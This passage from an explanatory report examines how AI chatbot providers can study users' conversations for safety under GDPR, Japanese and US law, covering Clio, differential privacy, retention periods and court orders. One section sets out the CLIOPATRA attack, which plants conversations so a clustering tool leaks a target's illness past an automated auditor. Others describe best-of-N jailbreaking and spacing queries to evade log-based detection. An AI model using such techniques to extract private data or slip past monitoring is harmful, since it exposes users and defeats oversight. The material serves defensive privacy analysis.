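The maximum fine in Europe rarely predicts what a company will pay. The Garante's €15 million fine was 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover for 2023, so that turnover was about €950 million and the 4% maximum was about €38 million. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a court in Luxembourg annulled a much larger fine, €746 million against Amazon, because the authority had not properly assessed whether the company was at fault. PPC Land cites an estimate that courts have annulled, or companies are contesting, nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018. A ban takes effect sooner than a fine, and Italy's 2023 ban changed ChatGPT far more than the fine did.

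Japan's PPC has so far had no power to impose fines itself. Under the 2026 amendment, it will be able to order a surcharge if a case meets all five of the conditions that A&O Shearman lists:

- The company committed one of the listed violations, such as improperly obtaining personal information or unlawfully giving it to a third party.
- It received money or something else of value for the violation, or for stopping it.
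- It did not take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
- The harm to people's rights and interests is significant.
- The violation affects more than 1,000 people.

The surcharge will correspond to what the company received. Nobody pays the provider for an in-house crisis study, so an unlawful one would almost certainly not incur the surcharge, even with a sample of 1,067 people. A&O Shearman's list of violations also omits the two a safety team is most likely to commit, which are using data beyond its stated purpose and acquiring sensitive data without consent. A provider that sold conversations to an outside laboratory without consent would be at much greater risk.

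The Federal Trade Commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can make the company give up what it gained. In 2021, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos, after alleging that Everalbum had misled users about the technology and kept photos from deactivated accounts. If a provider deceived the woman in Ohio about who would study her chats and then used the results to train a model, the Commission could seek deletion of both the data and the model. In Europe, the EDPB accepts in its opinion on AI models that authorities may also order a model's deletion if milder measures are not enough.

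### Applying the training cases to safety research

The authorities' findings about notice are the easiest to apply to research. The GDPR requires organizations to explain their purpose, choose a legal ground beforehand and protect sensitive data whenever they use personal data, including for research.

The outcome of the balancing test is harder to transfer from training to research, because the two intrude on privacy differently. The balance favours research in one respect, since researchers can report their results in a table and delete the sample, while a trained model may repeat someone's words to strangers, as Iruda did. But a study may require people to read whole conversations, as OpenAI's contractors did in Project Lily, while training is mostly automated. The Belgian authority's approval of training on ordinary chats therefore doesn't show that it would approve of researchers reading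 them.

The same caution applies to the Irish DPC's statement. The DPC objected to training on emails that an agent has read because it intrudes on private messages and because the people who wrote them probably knew nothing about the agent. Both reasons apply just as much when a safety researcher reads Claire's email. This weakens the case a company could argue, that the DPC objected only to training and so its safety team may study the emails. The company would also have to deal with Europe's separate rules on the secrecy of communications.

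Research has some legal advantages that training a commercial product usually lacks. For example, the GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose, and Canada has an exception for scholarly research. A provider can't claim these advantages if its study is mainly a way to produce training data. Engineers may reasonably want to use a study's findings to correct the model, but fine-tuning it on the woman's own words is training on her data, so the decisions about training apply directly.

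A provider can learn the Irish DPC's view of a safety study before anyone complains about it. The GDPR requires a written impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to put people at high risk, and a large study of mental-health conversations would almost certainly need one. If the assessment shows that the risk would remain high despite the provider's safeguards, the provider must consult the DPC before starting the study. The DPC then normally has eight weeks to give written advice, can extend that period by six weeks, and can forbid the study.

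## Analysis that reports only aggregates

A provider could more easily defend its crisis study to the Irish DPC and its own users if nobody had to read the conversations. In aggregate-only analysis, software processes the conversations and people see only results about groups, so the woman's town and her sister's name should never reach the safety team. But the software still has to process what she wrote, and the team learns less than it would from reading the text.

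### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024. It uses Claude models to read, sort and describe conversations. Anthropic sets out the process, which has six main steps:

1. Clio extracts "facets" from each conversation. These are answers to questions such as what the user asked for, which language she used and how many messages she sent.
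2. A small model writes the answer about the user's request as a short summary. Its instructions are to leave out names, places, phone numbers and other identifying details.
3. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into clusters by placing each one with the nearest cluster centre.
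4. Clio drops every cluster that contains too few conversations or too few different accounts.
5. A larger model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
6. A final model scores each description from 1 to 5 for privacy. A score of 3 means that the details might narrow the search to a few thousand people. Clio removes descriptions that score lower.

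The table shows what might happen to the woman's message. The outputs are invented.

| Stage | What exists about her conversation |
|---|---|
| Stored chat | Her full message, including Claire, Valbrune and her job |
| Summary | "The user sought support after stopping lithium without telling a relative" |
| Cluster | That summary and 239 similar ones |
| Description for analysts | "Discuss stopping psychiatric medication" |

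Analysts would see only the last row and the number 240. If they had also asked whether the chatbot warned users about stopping suddenly, they would see the percentage of the 240 conversations in which it did.

### Accuracy and privacy tests

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages, whose topics were known in advance. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

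Checking the tool also required staff to read some real conversations. They read 200, half of which the company's safety systems had flagged, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors they found were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

All these figures concern topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that in its original paper the company did not validate questions about the chatbot's behaviour or the user's emotional state. The safety team would ask about both in a crisis study, so it would have to validate those questions itself first.

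To test privacy, Anthropic ran its automated auditor on 5,000 real conversations. The auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. On a separate set of 1,237 examples with known answers, the auditor was right 98% of the time. This is good evidence against obvious leaks such as names and addresses. But the auditor was a Claude model checking the output of other Claude models, so the test could miss any detail that they all classified as harmless.

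### What Clio has found

Anthropic ran Clio on one million conversations from a week in October 2024, leaving out business customers. In a list published by the programmer Simon Willison, the largest categories were web and mobile app development (10.4%), content creation (9.2%), academic research and writing (7.2%), and education and careers (7.1%). Clio also found thousands of smaller clusters, on subjects including dream interpretation, disaster preparedness and crossword hints.

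Anthropic has also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers. In a separate sample of 500,000 conversations, it compared Clio's ratings of how worrying each cluster was with the classifiers' flags. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements revealed mistakes by the classifiers. They had flagged requests for help with CVs and lists of combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed sexually explicit text that users asked Claude to translate. Correcting the false alarms also protects privacy, because it gives staff fewer reasons to open innocent conversations.

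Anthropic has also used the topics to improve its models. Willison quotes an explanation that the company identified subjects on which Claude refused too often, then paid people to write new examples and generated artificial ones. A safety team could do the same after a crisis study, so that engineers could correct the chatbot's answers about lithium without training it on the woman's words.

The closest precedent for the crisis study is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which used Clio to look for conversations where an AI system might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Automated classifiers examined 1,499,397 interactions from one week in December 2025 and kept 110,233 (7.35%) for closer analysis, and nobody reviewed the raw conversations.

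In 2026 Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let three outside groups design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that the results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions, and that errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. If researchers ask what the chatbot did wrong, Claude will find a fault in every conversation, even when the chatbot behaved well. In an example from the appendix, Claude labels a correct answer "overconfidence" because it contains no hedging. A crisis study should therefore allow the answer "no problem".

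Cluster sizes are also a poor measure of how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, even though about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for counting and open-ended clusters for understanding what the categories contain.

### Fixed labels

OpenAI sorted chats into fixed categories for its 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*. According to *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), software first removed identifying details. Five classifiers then gave each chat labels from lists of up to 333 options, so the researchers could work with labels instead of messages. OpenAI published only results that combined data from at least 100 users.

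A fixed label can't reveal that someone takes lithium unless a researcher has put lithium on the list. Labels would also suit the crisis study, because the team already knows its two main questions, whether the user hinted at self-harm and whether the reply suggested help. They are less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought of, which is Clio's main strength. Labels can still expose people. Annamalai and colleagues point out that with so many labels, a rare combination may single out one conversation.

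Google's ATLAS project analyzed 15 million interactions to map how people use Gemini in the economy. Its software removes health information, contact details and financial records before the analysis. This protects people who confide in Gemini, but a crisis study could not use the same method because it would delete mentions of the medication the researchers want to study.

### Differential privacy

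Clio and OpenAI's system both depend on AI models to notice and remove private details. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), a team at Google, designed *Urania* so that its protection would not depend on how well a model follows instructions. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that one person's data barely changes them. An analysis M has this property if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E:

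Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the results, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including the woman's conversation can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely as it would be without it. If ε is 0.04, the factor is 1.04, so a reader of the results could learn almost nothing about whether her conversation was included.

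Urania starts with summaries and embeddings, as Clio does, but finds the cluster centres with a method that adds noise. It also adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a prepared list. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and sends only the most common keywords to another model, which writes the cluster's description without seeing any conversation. "Valbrune" can't appear in the keywords unless it was already on the list.

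This protection makes the results less complete. At the loosest setting tested, Urania covered 72% of the topics found by a similar system without noise. At the strictest setting it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even at that setting, the privacy parameters for the separate steps added up to about 5, which in the worst case allows one conversation to make a result 148 times as likely. An AI judge preferred Urania's remaining descriptions to the other system's in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but gave both sets average scores below 1.4 out of 5.

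Google has since achieved a much stronger privacy guarantee on a larger dataset. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which users created or edited images. They reported roughly 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, without looking at any image or individual prompt. Random sampling strengthens the guarantee because an outsider doesn't know whether a particular conversation was sampled. Strong differential privacy can therefore produce readable results from real logs, but nobody compared those results with the conversations, so the number of topics lost is unknown.

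Newer systems aim to answer more complicated questions. *SHIP* (2026), which describes Urania as a differentially private version of Clio, notes that earlier private methods mostly count one attribute at a time. The crisis study needs to count conversations with two attributes, where the user hinted at self-harm and the reply didn't suggest help. A team can avoid this limitation by combining both attributes into one yes-or-no question before the analysis starts.

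### How noise can hide one account's campaign

The amount of noise depends on how much one person can add to a count. The type of noise that Urania adds to its counts has a standard deviation, or typical error size, of roughly √2 × k ÷ ε, where k is the largest number of entries that the guarantee has to hide.

Suppose a provider counts conversations that ask for fake product reviews and sets ε to 1. If each user can contribute only one conversation, the standard deviation is:

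√2 × 1 ÷ 1 ≈ 1.4

If one user may contribute 20 conversations, the noise has to be large enough to hide all 20:

√2 × 20 ÷ 1 ≈ 28

Now suppose that a single account has asked for fake reviews in 20 conversations and nobody else has asked for any. The published count could easily be −5 or 45. Noise alone would produce a count of 20 or more about 19% of the time, so the safety team couldn't tell whether there was a campaign.

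The method is designed to hide what any one user did, whether that was confiding in the chatbot or using it for fraud. But a campaign that used 1,000 accounts would be easy to see because it would add 20,000 conversations to the count.

The provider could protect single conversations instead of users, as in both Google studies. The noise would then be about 1.4 and the campaign would stand out, but the guarantee would be much weaker for frequent users. For someone with 20 conversations, the effective ε is 20, which allows a result to become 485 million times as likely. If the woman wrote about lithium every evening for three weeks, the pattern as a whole would have almost no guaranteed protection. Liu and colleagues describe protection for whole users as an open problem. Using only one conversation per user would solve it but reduce the campaign to a single entry.

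Noise affects the crisis study less if the sample is large. In the earlier sample of 1,067 messages, noise with a standard deviation of 28 would shift the chatbot's failure rate by about 2.6 percentage points. In a sample of 100,000, it would shift the rate by 0.03 points. Differential privacy therefore gives providers a reason to analyse more conversations, but the GDPR requires them to use no more personal data than they need. A provider would have to explain why having software scan 100,000 conversations intrudes less than letting people read about a thousand.

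### Why rare failures disappear

Suppose that an update causes a chatbot to tell users, in one conversation per million, that they can safely stop lithium overnight. The expected number of cases in a sample of one million is:

1,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 1

There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no case. If it contains one, any minimum cluster size above one removes it. With a minimum of 50, the provider would need about 50 million conversations to expect 50 cases. At Clio's estimated 2024 cost of $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, the run would come to about $24,000. The software would also have to put all 50 cases in the same cluster, although the users might have nothing else in common.

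Anthropic acknowledges that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Differential privacy has the same weakness, since noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 easily hides a count of one.

At OpenAI's estimated rate, a million messages include about 500 with signs of suicidal thinking, well above a minimum cluster size of 50. But if one in 20 of those also mentioned lithium, a cluster about lithium would have only 25 messages and would be left out of the results. The team could report how the chatbot generally treats people in crisis, but might miss a dangerous error that affects one group of patients.

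Providers usually have to search for rare failures directly. They can write a classifier for a specific failure or follow up on users' complaints, but someone then has to read the conversations they find.

### Can private details leak?

*CLIOPATRA* describes the most thorough published attack on a system like Clio. Annamalai and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows a few facts about someone and wants to learn her illness. The attacker plants conversations designed to be grouped with hers and to make the model include private details in its description of the group. The team tested the attack on its own copy of Clio, using 100 artificial medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat collection. In the main test, the attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom.

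When Claude models ran the copy, the attack identified the right illness in up to 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a guess based only on the known facts. A more cautious version, which answered only when the description contained clear evidence, gave an answer in 17% of cases and was always right. With the open model Qwen, the cautious version answered in 65% of cases, and 98% of those answers were right.

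Larger datasets gave more protection. In a set of 100,000 conversations, the cautious attack with Claude worked for only 2% of the targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

The team gave the automated auditor 163 descriptions that had revealed someone's illness, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the top score, because they contained no names or addresses and the auditor treated age, gender and illness as general information. Its instructions include a description of a user's severe suicidal thoughts as an example that deserves the top score. That score makes sense if the description covers a cluster of hundreds of people, but not if it is really about one of them.

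The same attack was less reliable against Urania. With Claude models and an ε of 25, a far weaker privacy setting than providers normally use, 48% of the cautious attack's answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio. Kairouz, one of the three researchers, works at Google and helped design Urania, but other teams can repeat the comparison using the published method.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling and pass a staff review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and people they know may learn a study's design in advance. But an attacker can't control whether the target's own conversation is in the sample. If a study draws one conversation in a thousand,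 the attack fails for 99.9% of possible targets. The risk to most users seems small, though it would grow if a provider ran many studies or sampled a large share of its traffic.

A privacy team at Imperial College London also tested the results of Anthropic's 2026 studies before publication. In two weeks, the team could not identify any user, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster as a result. The audit is reassuring about the published descriptions, but Anthropic asked the team to imagine an attacker who works only from published material, so the audit doesn't show whether planted conversations could make Clio reveal more.

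Numbers alone can also leak information. In one of Anthropic's examples, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Even if the software hides the last category for being too small, readers can work out that exactly one user was highly frustrated. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

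### Aggregation still needs a legal ground

Producing results from personal data counts as processing that data even if the results are anonymous, just as anonymising a log does. The GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, automated or not, including organising, structuring, consulting and combining. Clio's software does most of these things to the woman's message before it forms any clusters. In Lyon, the provider therefore needs its legal ground and its Article 9 exception before it starts the run.

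The GDPR also applies to the intermediate data the software creates, such as summaries and embeddings. A summary stating that a user has stopped taking lithium is health data, just as a self-harm flag is, for as long as the provider can link it to her account. The provider has to protect this intermediate data even if no employee ever opens it.

Aggregation improves the provider's legal position. In the balancing test, the provider can argue that no stranger will read a user's words. The GDPR's presumption of compatibility for scientific research also covers statistical purposes, which could help an internal study that is not meant for publication and might not count as research. The GDPR doesn't limit this rule to public statistics offices, but a provider can't be sure that an authority would accept its internal counts as statistics. The Article 9 exception for statistics, like the one for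 research, depends on EU or national law.

A user who objects to the analysis has to do so before it runs, because nobody can remove one conversation from a finished count. The provider would therefore have to announce the study in advance and exclude anyone who opted out. For the coding conversations in its 2026 studies, Anthropic sampled only users who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models. It mentions no such condition for ordinary Claude.ai chats, so users who had switched training off couldn't tell whether those studies might include their chats.

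The rules are looser in Osaka, where the PPC doesn't require a company that turns personal information into statistics to list this as a separate purpose. In Ohio, the provider mainly has to keep its promises, so if it tells users that staff see only aggregates, it can't let staff open the underlying chats. Under Washington's health-data law, the provider would need consent or an exemption for the analysis itself, no matter how general the published results were.

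### When results lead back to accounts

Unlike the crisis study, abuse monitoring requires linking conversations to accounts. A provider also needs that link to send help to someone in immediate danger, and it may have to read individual conversations to find out whether an alarming cluster reflects a real problem or a mistake by the model.

For this work, Anthropic uses the separate safety version of Clio, which has no minimum cluster size and no automated privacy audit. Authorised staff can start from a cluster, such as Anthropic's example "incite hateful behavior", identify accounts for further review and act against any that have broken the rules. The company doesn't ban anyone automatically because of a cluster, which matters because a cluster may include conversations that don't belong in it.

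Once staff can trace a result back to an account, they no longer see only aggregates. The results are then personal data, however general the descriptions, and users keep their rights over them. The privacy tests offer little reassurance here, because Anthropic tested the version with all its protections, and its threat model for outside research excludes its own internal use of the tool. Protection depends instead on who has access, what they may look for and whether anyone checks what they did. A provider that runs both versions should tell users about each, because a promise about the research version could otherwise mislead them about the safety version.

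Research results can also prompt an investigation. When a study finds violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. The team learns what to search for, though it doesn't receive a list of accounts. The GDPR's explanatory notes say that statistical results should not support decisions about particular people. A provider that used a study to decide whose accounts to inspect would struggle to defend the study as purely statistical. A general finding that fraud is increasing is easier to defend than a cluster so specific that it leads investigators to a few users.

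Sometimes users would benefit from being traceable. Suppose the crisis study finds that the chatbot told 240 people they could safely stop taking lithium abruptly. If the provider had kept only aggregates, it could correct the chatbot but couldn't warn those people. If it had kept the link to their accounts, software could send each of them a warning without showing staff their names. The woman might be grateful for the warning, but she would also learn from it that the provider had analysed her conversation and recorded that she had stopped her medication.

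## How long conversations may be kept

A provider can warn users about a dangerous answer only while it still has a record of which accounts received it. Keeping conversations longer helps with other safety work too, but it means a thief, a court or a buyer could obtain more of them. Under the GDPR, companies may keep personal data only as long as they need it for a specified purpose. Under Japan's privacy law, they should try to delete personal data they no longer need. In most of the United States, the main limit is what the provider has promised users about storage.

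### Storage and erasure under the GDPR

The GDPR doesn't set a fixed time limit, but a controller may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The provider can keep the woman's conversation while it is in her history, because showing it to her is part of the service. That purpose doesn't justify keeping a separate copy for researchers.

Research has its own, more generous rule. A controller may keep data after the original purpose has ended if it will use them solely for research and adopts safeguards. The EDPB's draft guidelines on research add several conditions:

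- The controller must set the storage period, or the criteria for it, before it starts, and tell people.
- If it can't yet name a future project, it can name an area of research. It must explain how it expects to use the data, but doesn't need a full research plan.
- It must work out which kinds of data those projects need, taking particular care with health data.
- It must regularly review whether it still needs the data, and whether it could anonymise or pseudonymise them.

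When a study ends, the controller can usually keep the data for as long as others need to check the results, for example during peer review. The safety team could therefore keep its sample of 1,067 messages until reviewers had finished with the paper. It couldn't keep every conversation in case one proved useful, because the EDPB rejects storage for "generic" research. The longer period also covers only data used "solely" for research, so the provider can't rely on it if the staff who ban accounts or train models can also use the research copy.

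The woman can demand that the provider delete her data in several situations, such as when it no longer needs the data or when she withdraws the consent it relied on. The provider can refuse for the sake of research only if it has adopted safeguards and deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Losing one message out of 1,067 would not seriously impair the study. The exception would be more useful to the provider if a news story about the study led hundreds of people in the sample to ask for deletion at once.

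### Japan and the United States

Under Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), a company must try to delete personal data without delay once it no longer needs them. Because the duty is only to try, a provider that deletes late doesn't automatically break the law. Since 2022, people have also been able to demand that a company stop using or delete data it no longer needs. A user who wanted a conversation deleted on this ground would have to argue that the provider had no remaining use for it, which is difficult if the provider's published purposes include safety research. This right doesn't cover pseudonymised copies, although the provider must still try to delete them once it no longer needs them.

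California requires a business to tell people how long it intends to keep each category of personal information, or how it will decide. The business may not keep the information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose it disclosed. Residents can demand deletion, except where it would seriously impair public or peer-reviewed research. This exception is worded like the GDPR's, but it applies only if the person gave informed consent to the research. The right to deletion covers only information that the business collected from the person making the request, so people can't use it to remove what someone else typed about them.

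An adult chatbot user in Ohio depends on the provider's promises to delete chats, which the Federal Trade Commission can enforce. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the government alleged that it had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and had failed to delete transcripts when parents asked. That case rested partly on the federal children's privacy law, so the penalty for misleading an adult might be much smaller.

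### What the providers keep

The table shows retention periods for personal accounts in late 2026. OpenAI (*Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*) and Anthropic (*How long do you store my data?*) both promise to remove deleted chats from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions. Google's *Gemini* gives a default of 18 months, which users can shorten or lengthen. Google set out the three-year period for human-reviewed chats in a March 2025 notice, and that period still applies, according to Terms.Law, a legal-information site.

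| Provider | Ordinary chats | What the provider may keep for longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | De-identified copies, and chats it needs for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Flagged chats for two years, safety scores for seven, feedback for five, and de-identified training data for five |
| Google | 18 months by default | Chats that human reviewers have read, for up to three years |
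| Meta | As long as it needs them, decided case by case | Data it needs to prevent harm or investigate violations |

Meta's privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, lists reasons for keeping data but sets no fixed period. Users can delete all their Meta AI chats in the app. In a chat with a business's AI, they can type "/reset". Meta says this deletes the current conversation for the user, Meta and the business.

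Anthropic publishes the most detailed retention schedule. If a classifier wrongly flags the woman's remark as a violation, the company may delete the text after two years but keep the score for five more, when nobody could reread her words to discover the mistake. Anthropic may also de-identify chats for research and keep them beyond its usual periods. In Lyon, it could keep them indefinitely only if they were truly anonymous, because the GDPR still applies to de-identified text that someone could trace to her.

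The woman left her conversation in her history, so OpenAI or Anthropic would still have it at the time of the study six weeks later. If she had deleted it the same evening, the company would normally have erased it about two weeks before the study. A temporary ChatGPT conversation would also be gone, since OpenAI may keep it for no more than 30 days for safety purposes.

Under Google's 2025 notice, users who turned off Gemini activity to keep their chats out of training also reduced the storage period for those chats to 72 hours. After that, the safety team would be unable to study a conversation unless the user had submitted feedback or a reviewer had already selected it.

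### Zero data retention for businesses

Business customers can negotiate much shorter periods. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs from its developer interface for up to 30 days. These logs may include prompts, answers and classifier results. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* also gives 30 days for the developer interface, but two years for flagged conversations and seven years for their scores.

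Under a "zero data retention" contract, the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after processing them. Customers need the provider's approval for such a contract, and people with personal ChatGPT accounts can't get one, even if they pay for their accounts. Even under such a contract, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them.

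In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its strongest models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days because some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default no staff can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that software has flagged. A log the reviewers can't alter records each time they do. The rule also applied to customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

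Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses objected to the requirement. Banks, hospitals and law firms said they couldn't use the models with confidential material, and Microsoft restricted its staff's use. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30 days as the default retention period for its strongest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal work, but only until the company's new monitoring system is ready.

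OpenAI publicly took the opposite position and kept zero retention for its strongest models. The two companies' rules are closer than their announcements suggest, however, because OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers after written notice. Under one form of withdrawal, it may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests in encrypted logs that its staff normally can't read. Under another, which it calls "Safety Retention", it keeps only what its classifiers flag, and staff may read that content. It can impose Safety Retention only where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

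If the online pharmacy in the earlier example had a zero-retention contract, the AI company would have no record of the customer's question about lithium. The pharmacy might still keep one, for a period set by its own retention policy.

### What deletion costs safety work

An OpenAI executive gave Axios an example of misuse that a single chat would not reveal. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from a system administrator, but together they look like preparation for an attack.

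Suppose that an attacker spreads ten such questions over three months, one every ten days, and the provider deletes each after 30 days. When a new question arrives, the provider still has those from 10 and 20 days earlier. It may also have the one from 30 days earlier, depending on the hour at which it deletes. The most it can see at once is:

30 ÷ 10 + 1 = 4 questions

Suppose a user asks ten related questions in separate conversations over 90 days. The provider would have to store conversations for all 90 days to see the ten questions together. If it stores no conversations and keeps no other record, it sees only one question at a time, and an alarm that requires five related questions never goes off.

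Longer storage doesn't fully solve this. It mainly slows attackers down, because those who have read the retention policy can space out their questions. With a 30-day limit, someone who asks a question every 31 days never has two on file. But asking ten questions then takes 279 days, and the company may have fixed the weakness by then.

Many attacks are quick. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. A provider could catch this with a few days of logs, or a few hours if the attacker sends all the versions at once. Keeping logs for thirty days is therefore a reasonable compromise for detecting automated attacks, but it offers little protection against a careful person who works over several months.

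For research on people in crisis, the main problem is that users choose what to delete. Suppose they delete 30% of conversations that hint at self-harm and 5% of all others. A study that starts after the deleted chats have disappeared would find:

0.70 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 74% of the true rate

The team would underestimate how common such conversations are by about a quarter. It could avoid most of this error, without keeping anything longer, by counting conversations within a day or two of receiving them. Counting early wouldn't help researchers who need to follow the same people over time, for example to find out whether months of affectionate replies had made someone more isolated.

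### A court order to keep deleted chats

The longer a provider stores conversations, the more of them could be seen by people whom neither the user nor the provider had in mind. Someone who has five conversations a day has about 150 on file under a 30-day limit, and 3,650 under a two-year limit.

*The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve and segregate chat logs it would otherwise have deleted (Gross, 2026, *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*). The publishers feared that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be especially likely to delete the evidence.

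The order covered ordinary consumer accounts, including paid ones, and most business use of the developer interface. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists the exceptions: the Enterprise and Edu versions of ChatGPT and customers with zero-retention contracts. People who had confided in ChatGPT and then deleted their chats therefore lost privacy that the companies best able to negotiate kept. VentureBeat quotes a user's astonished post, viewed more than a million times, about deleted chats "being saved to be investigated by a judge".

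OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025. The company no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but it continued to store some from elsewhere, dating from April to September 2025. It said only a small legal and security team could open them, and only to meet legal obligations, so a safety team could not have used them for research.

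In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a different set of conversations: 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and produce only the relevant conversations, saying that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. Wang refused. She considered users' privacy protected because the sample was a small part of OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, the company would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted who could read the sample. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. He found that ChatGPT users, who had typed their messages voluntarily, had a weaker claim to privacy than people whose phone calls were secretly recorded.

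The 20 million logs came from OpenAI's normal storage, although the preservation order caused more outcry. Any provider that keeps chats until users delete them holds a similar archive. If the woman's message were in such a sample, a lawyer in a copyright case could read about her lithium. Software that removed her name might well leave in the mention of the only vet in Valbrune, which could identify her.

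A provider that keeps conversations because of an American court order also has trouble justifying this in Europe. The GDPR recognises legal obligations only under EU or member state law, so the provider can't cite an order from New York as its legal ground. It would have to rely on its legitimate interest in defending a lawsuit and, for health data, on the exception for legal claims.

### Selling the chats of a bankrupt company

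A provider's promises are also less reliable if the provider fails. If a company that runs companion chatbots goes bankrupt, its users' conversations may be among the most valuable things it can sell to pay its creditors.

The sale might exclude the accounts and data of people under 18, but that would protect only those whose age the company knew. The new owner would still get the chats of a 14-year-old who had given a false date of birth.

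American bankruptcy law offers limited protection. If a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbade it to transfer personal data to outsiders, it can't sell the data unless the court appoints a privacy ombudsman, holds a hearing and approves the sale. This safeguard doesn't apply if the policy allowed transfers as part of a sale of the business, as many do. A user in Ohio would then have to rely on the buyer to follow the old policy, or on the Federal Trade Commission to enforce it.

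In Japan, a company that takes over a business can receive its personal data without users' consent, but can use the data only for the original purposes unless users agree to new ones. In France, the buyer would need its own legal ground for using the data and an exception that allows it to process health data. A buyer that wanted to study or train on years of intimate chats would therefore face more obstacles in Europe and Japan than in Ohio. Wherever the user lives, a provider could not transfer a conversation it had already deleted.

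### Middle courses

Providers can keep part of the record, or keep all of it where their staff can't read it. The table compares four ways of doing this, using the ten questions and the crisis study as tests.

| What the provider keeps | Can it detect the ten questions? | Can it study the woman's conversation? | What a court or buyer could get from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags without text | Yes, if every question leaves a flag | No, but it can count similar cases | Flags |
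| Only flagged chats | No, if each question looks harmless | Only if software flagged it | The chats most likely to be sensitive |
| A separate research sample | No, because the sample is only for research | Yes, if the sample includes it | The sample |
| Encrypted chats with the customer's keys | Software can, within the storage period | Only if the customer shares it | Safety signals, but no readable text |

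**Flags without text.** A provider could write a short note about each suspicious question, such as "asked about avoiding detection", and delete the question itself after 30 days. If ten such questions were spread over 90 days, the provider would end up with ten notes but the text of only the last three or four questions. It could not check the other notes for mistakes. In the earlier example of a detector for suicidal thinking, if the provider kept the flags and deleted the messages, about 95% of the people on its list would be wrongly flagged, and it would have no way to correct the list. Such notes should expire quickly. Anthropic's seven-year retention of safety scores is hard to justify unless the company checked the scores while it still had the text.

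Keeping only flagged chats avoids storing most users' conversations and works well for investigating known kinds of abuse. It works less well for research, because flagged chats don't show what the classifier missed. Also keeping a small random sample of unflagged chats would fill that gap. OpenAI's encrypted logs for some business customers may already include such a sample, though normally only software reviews it.

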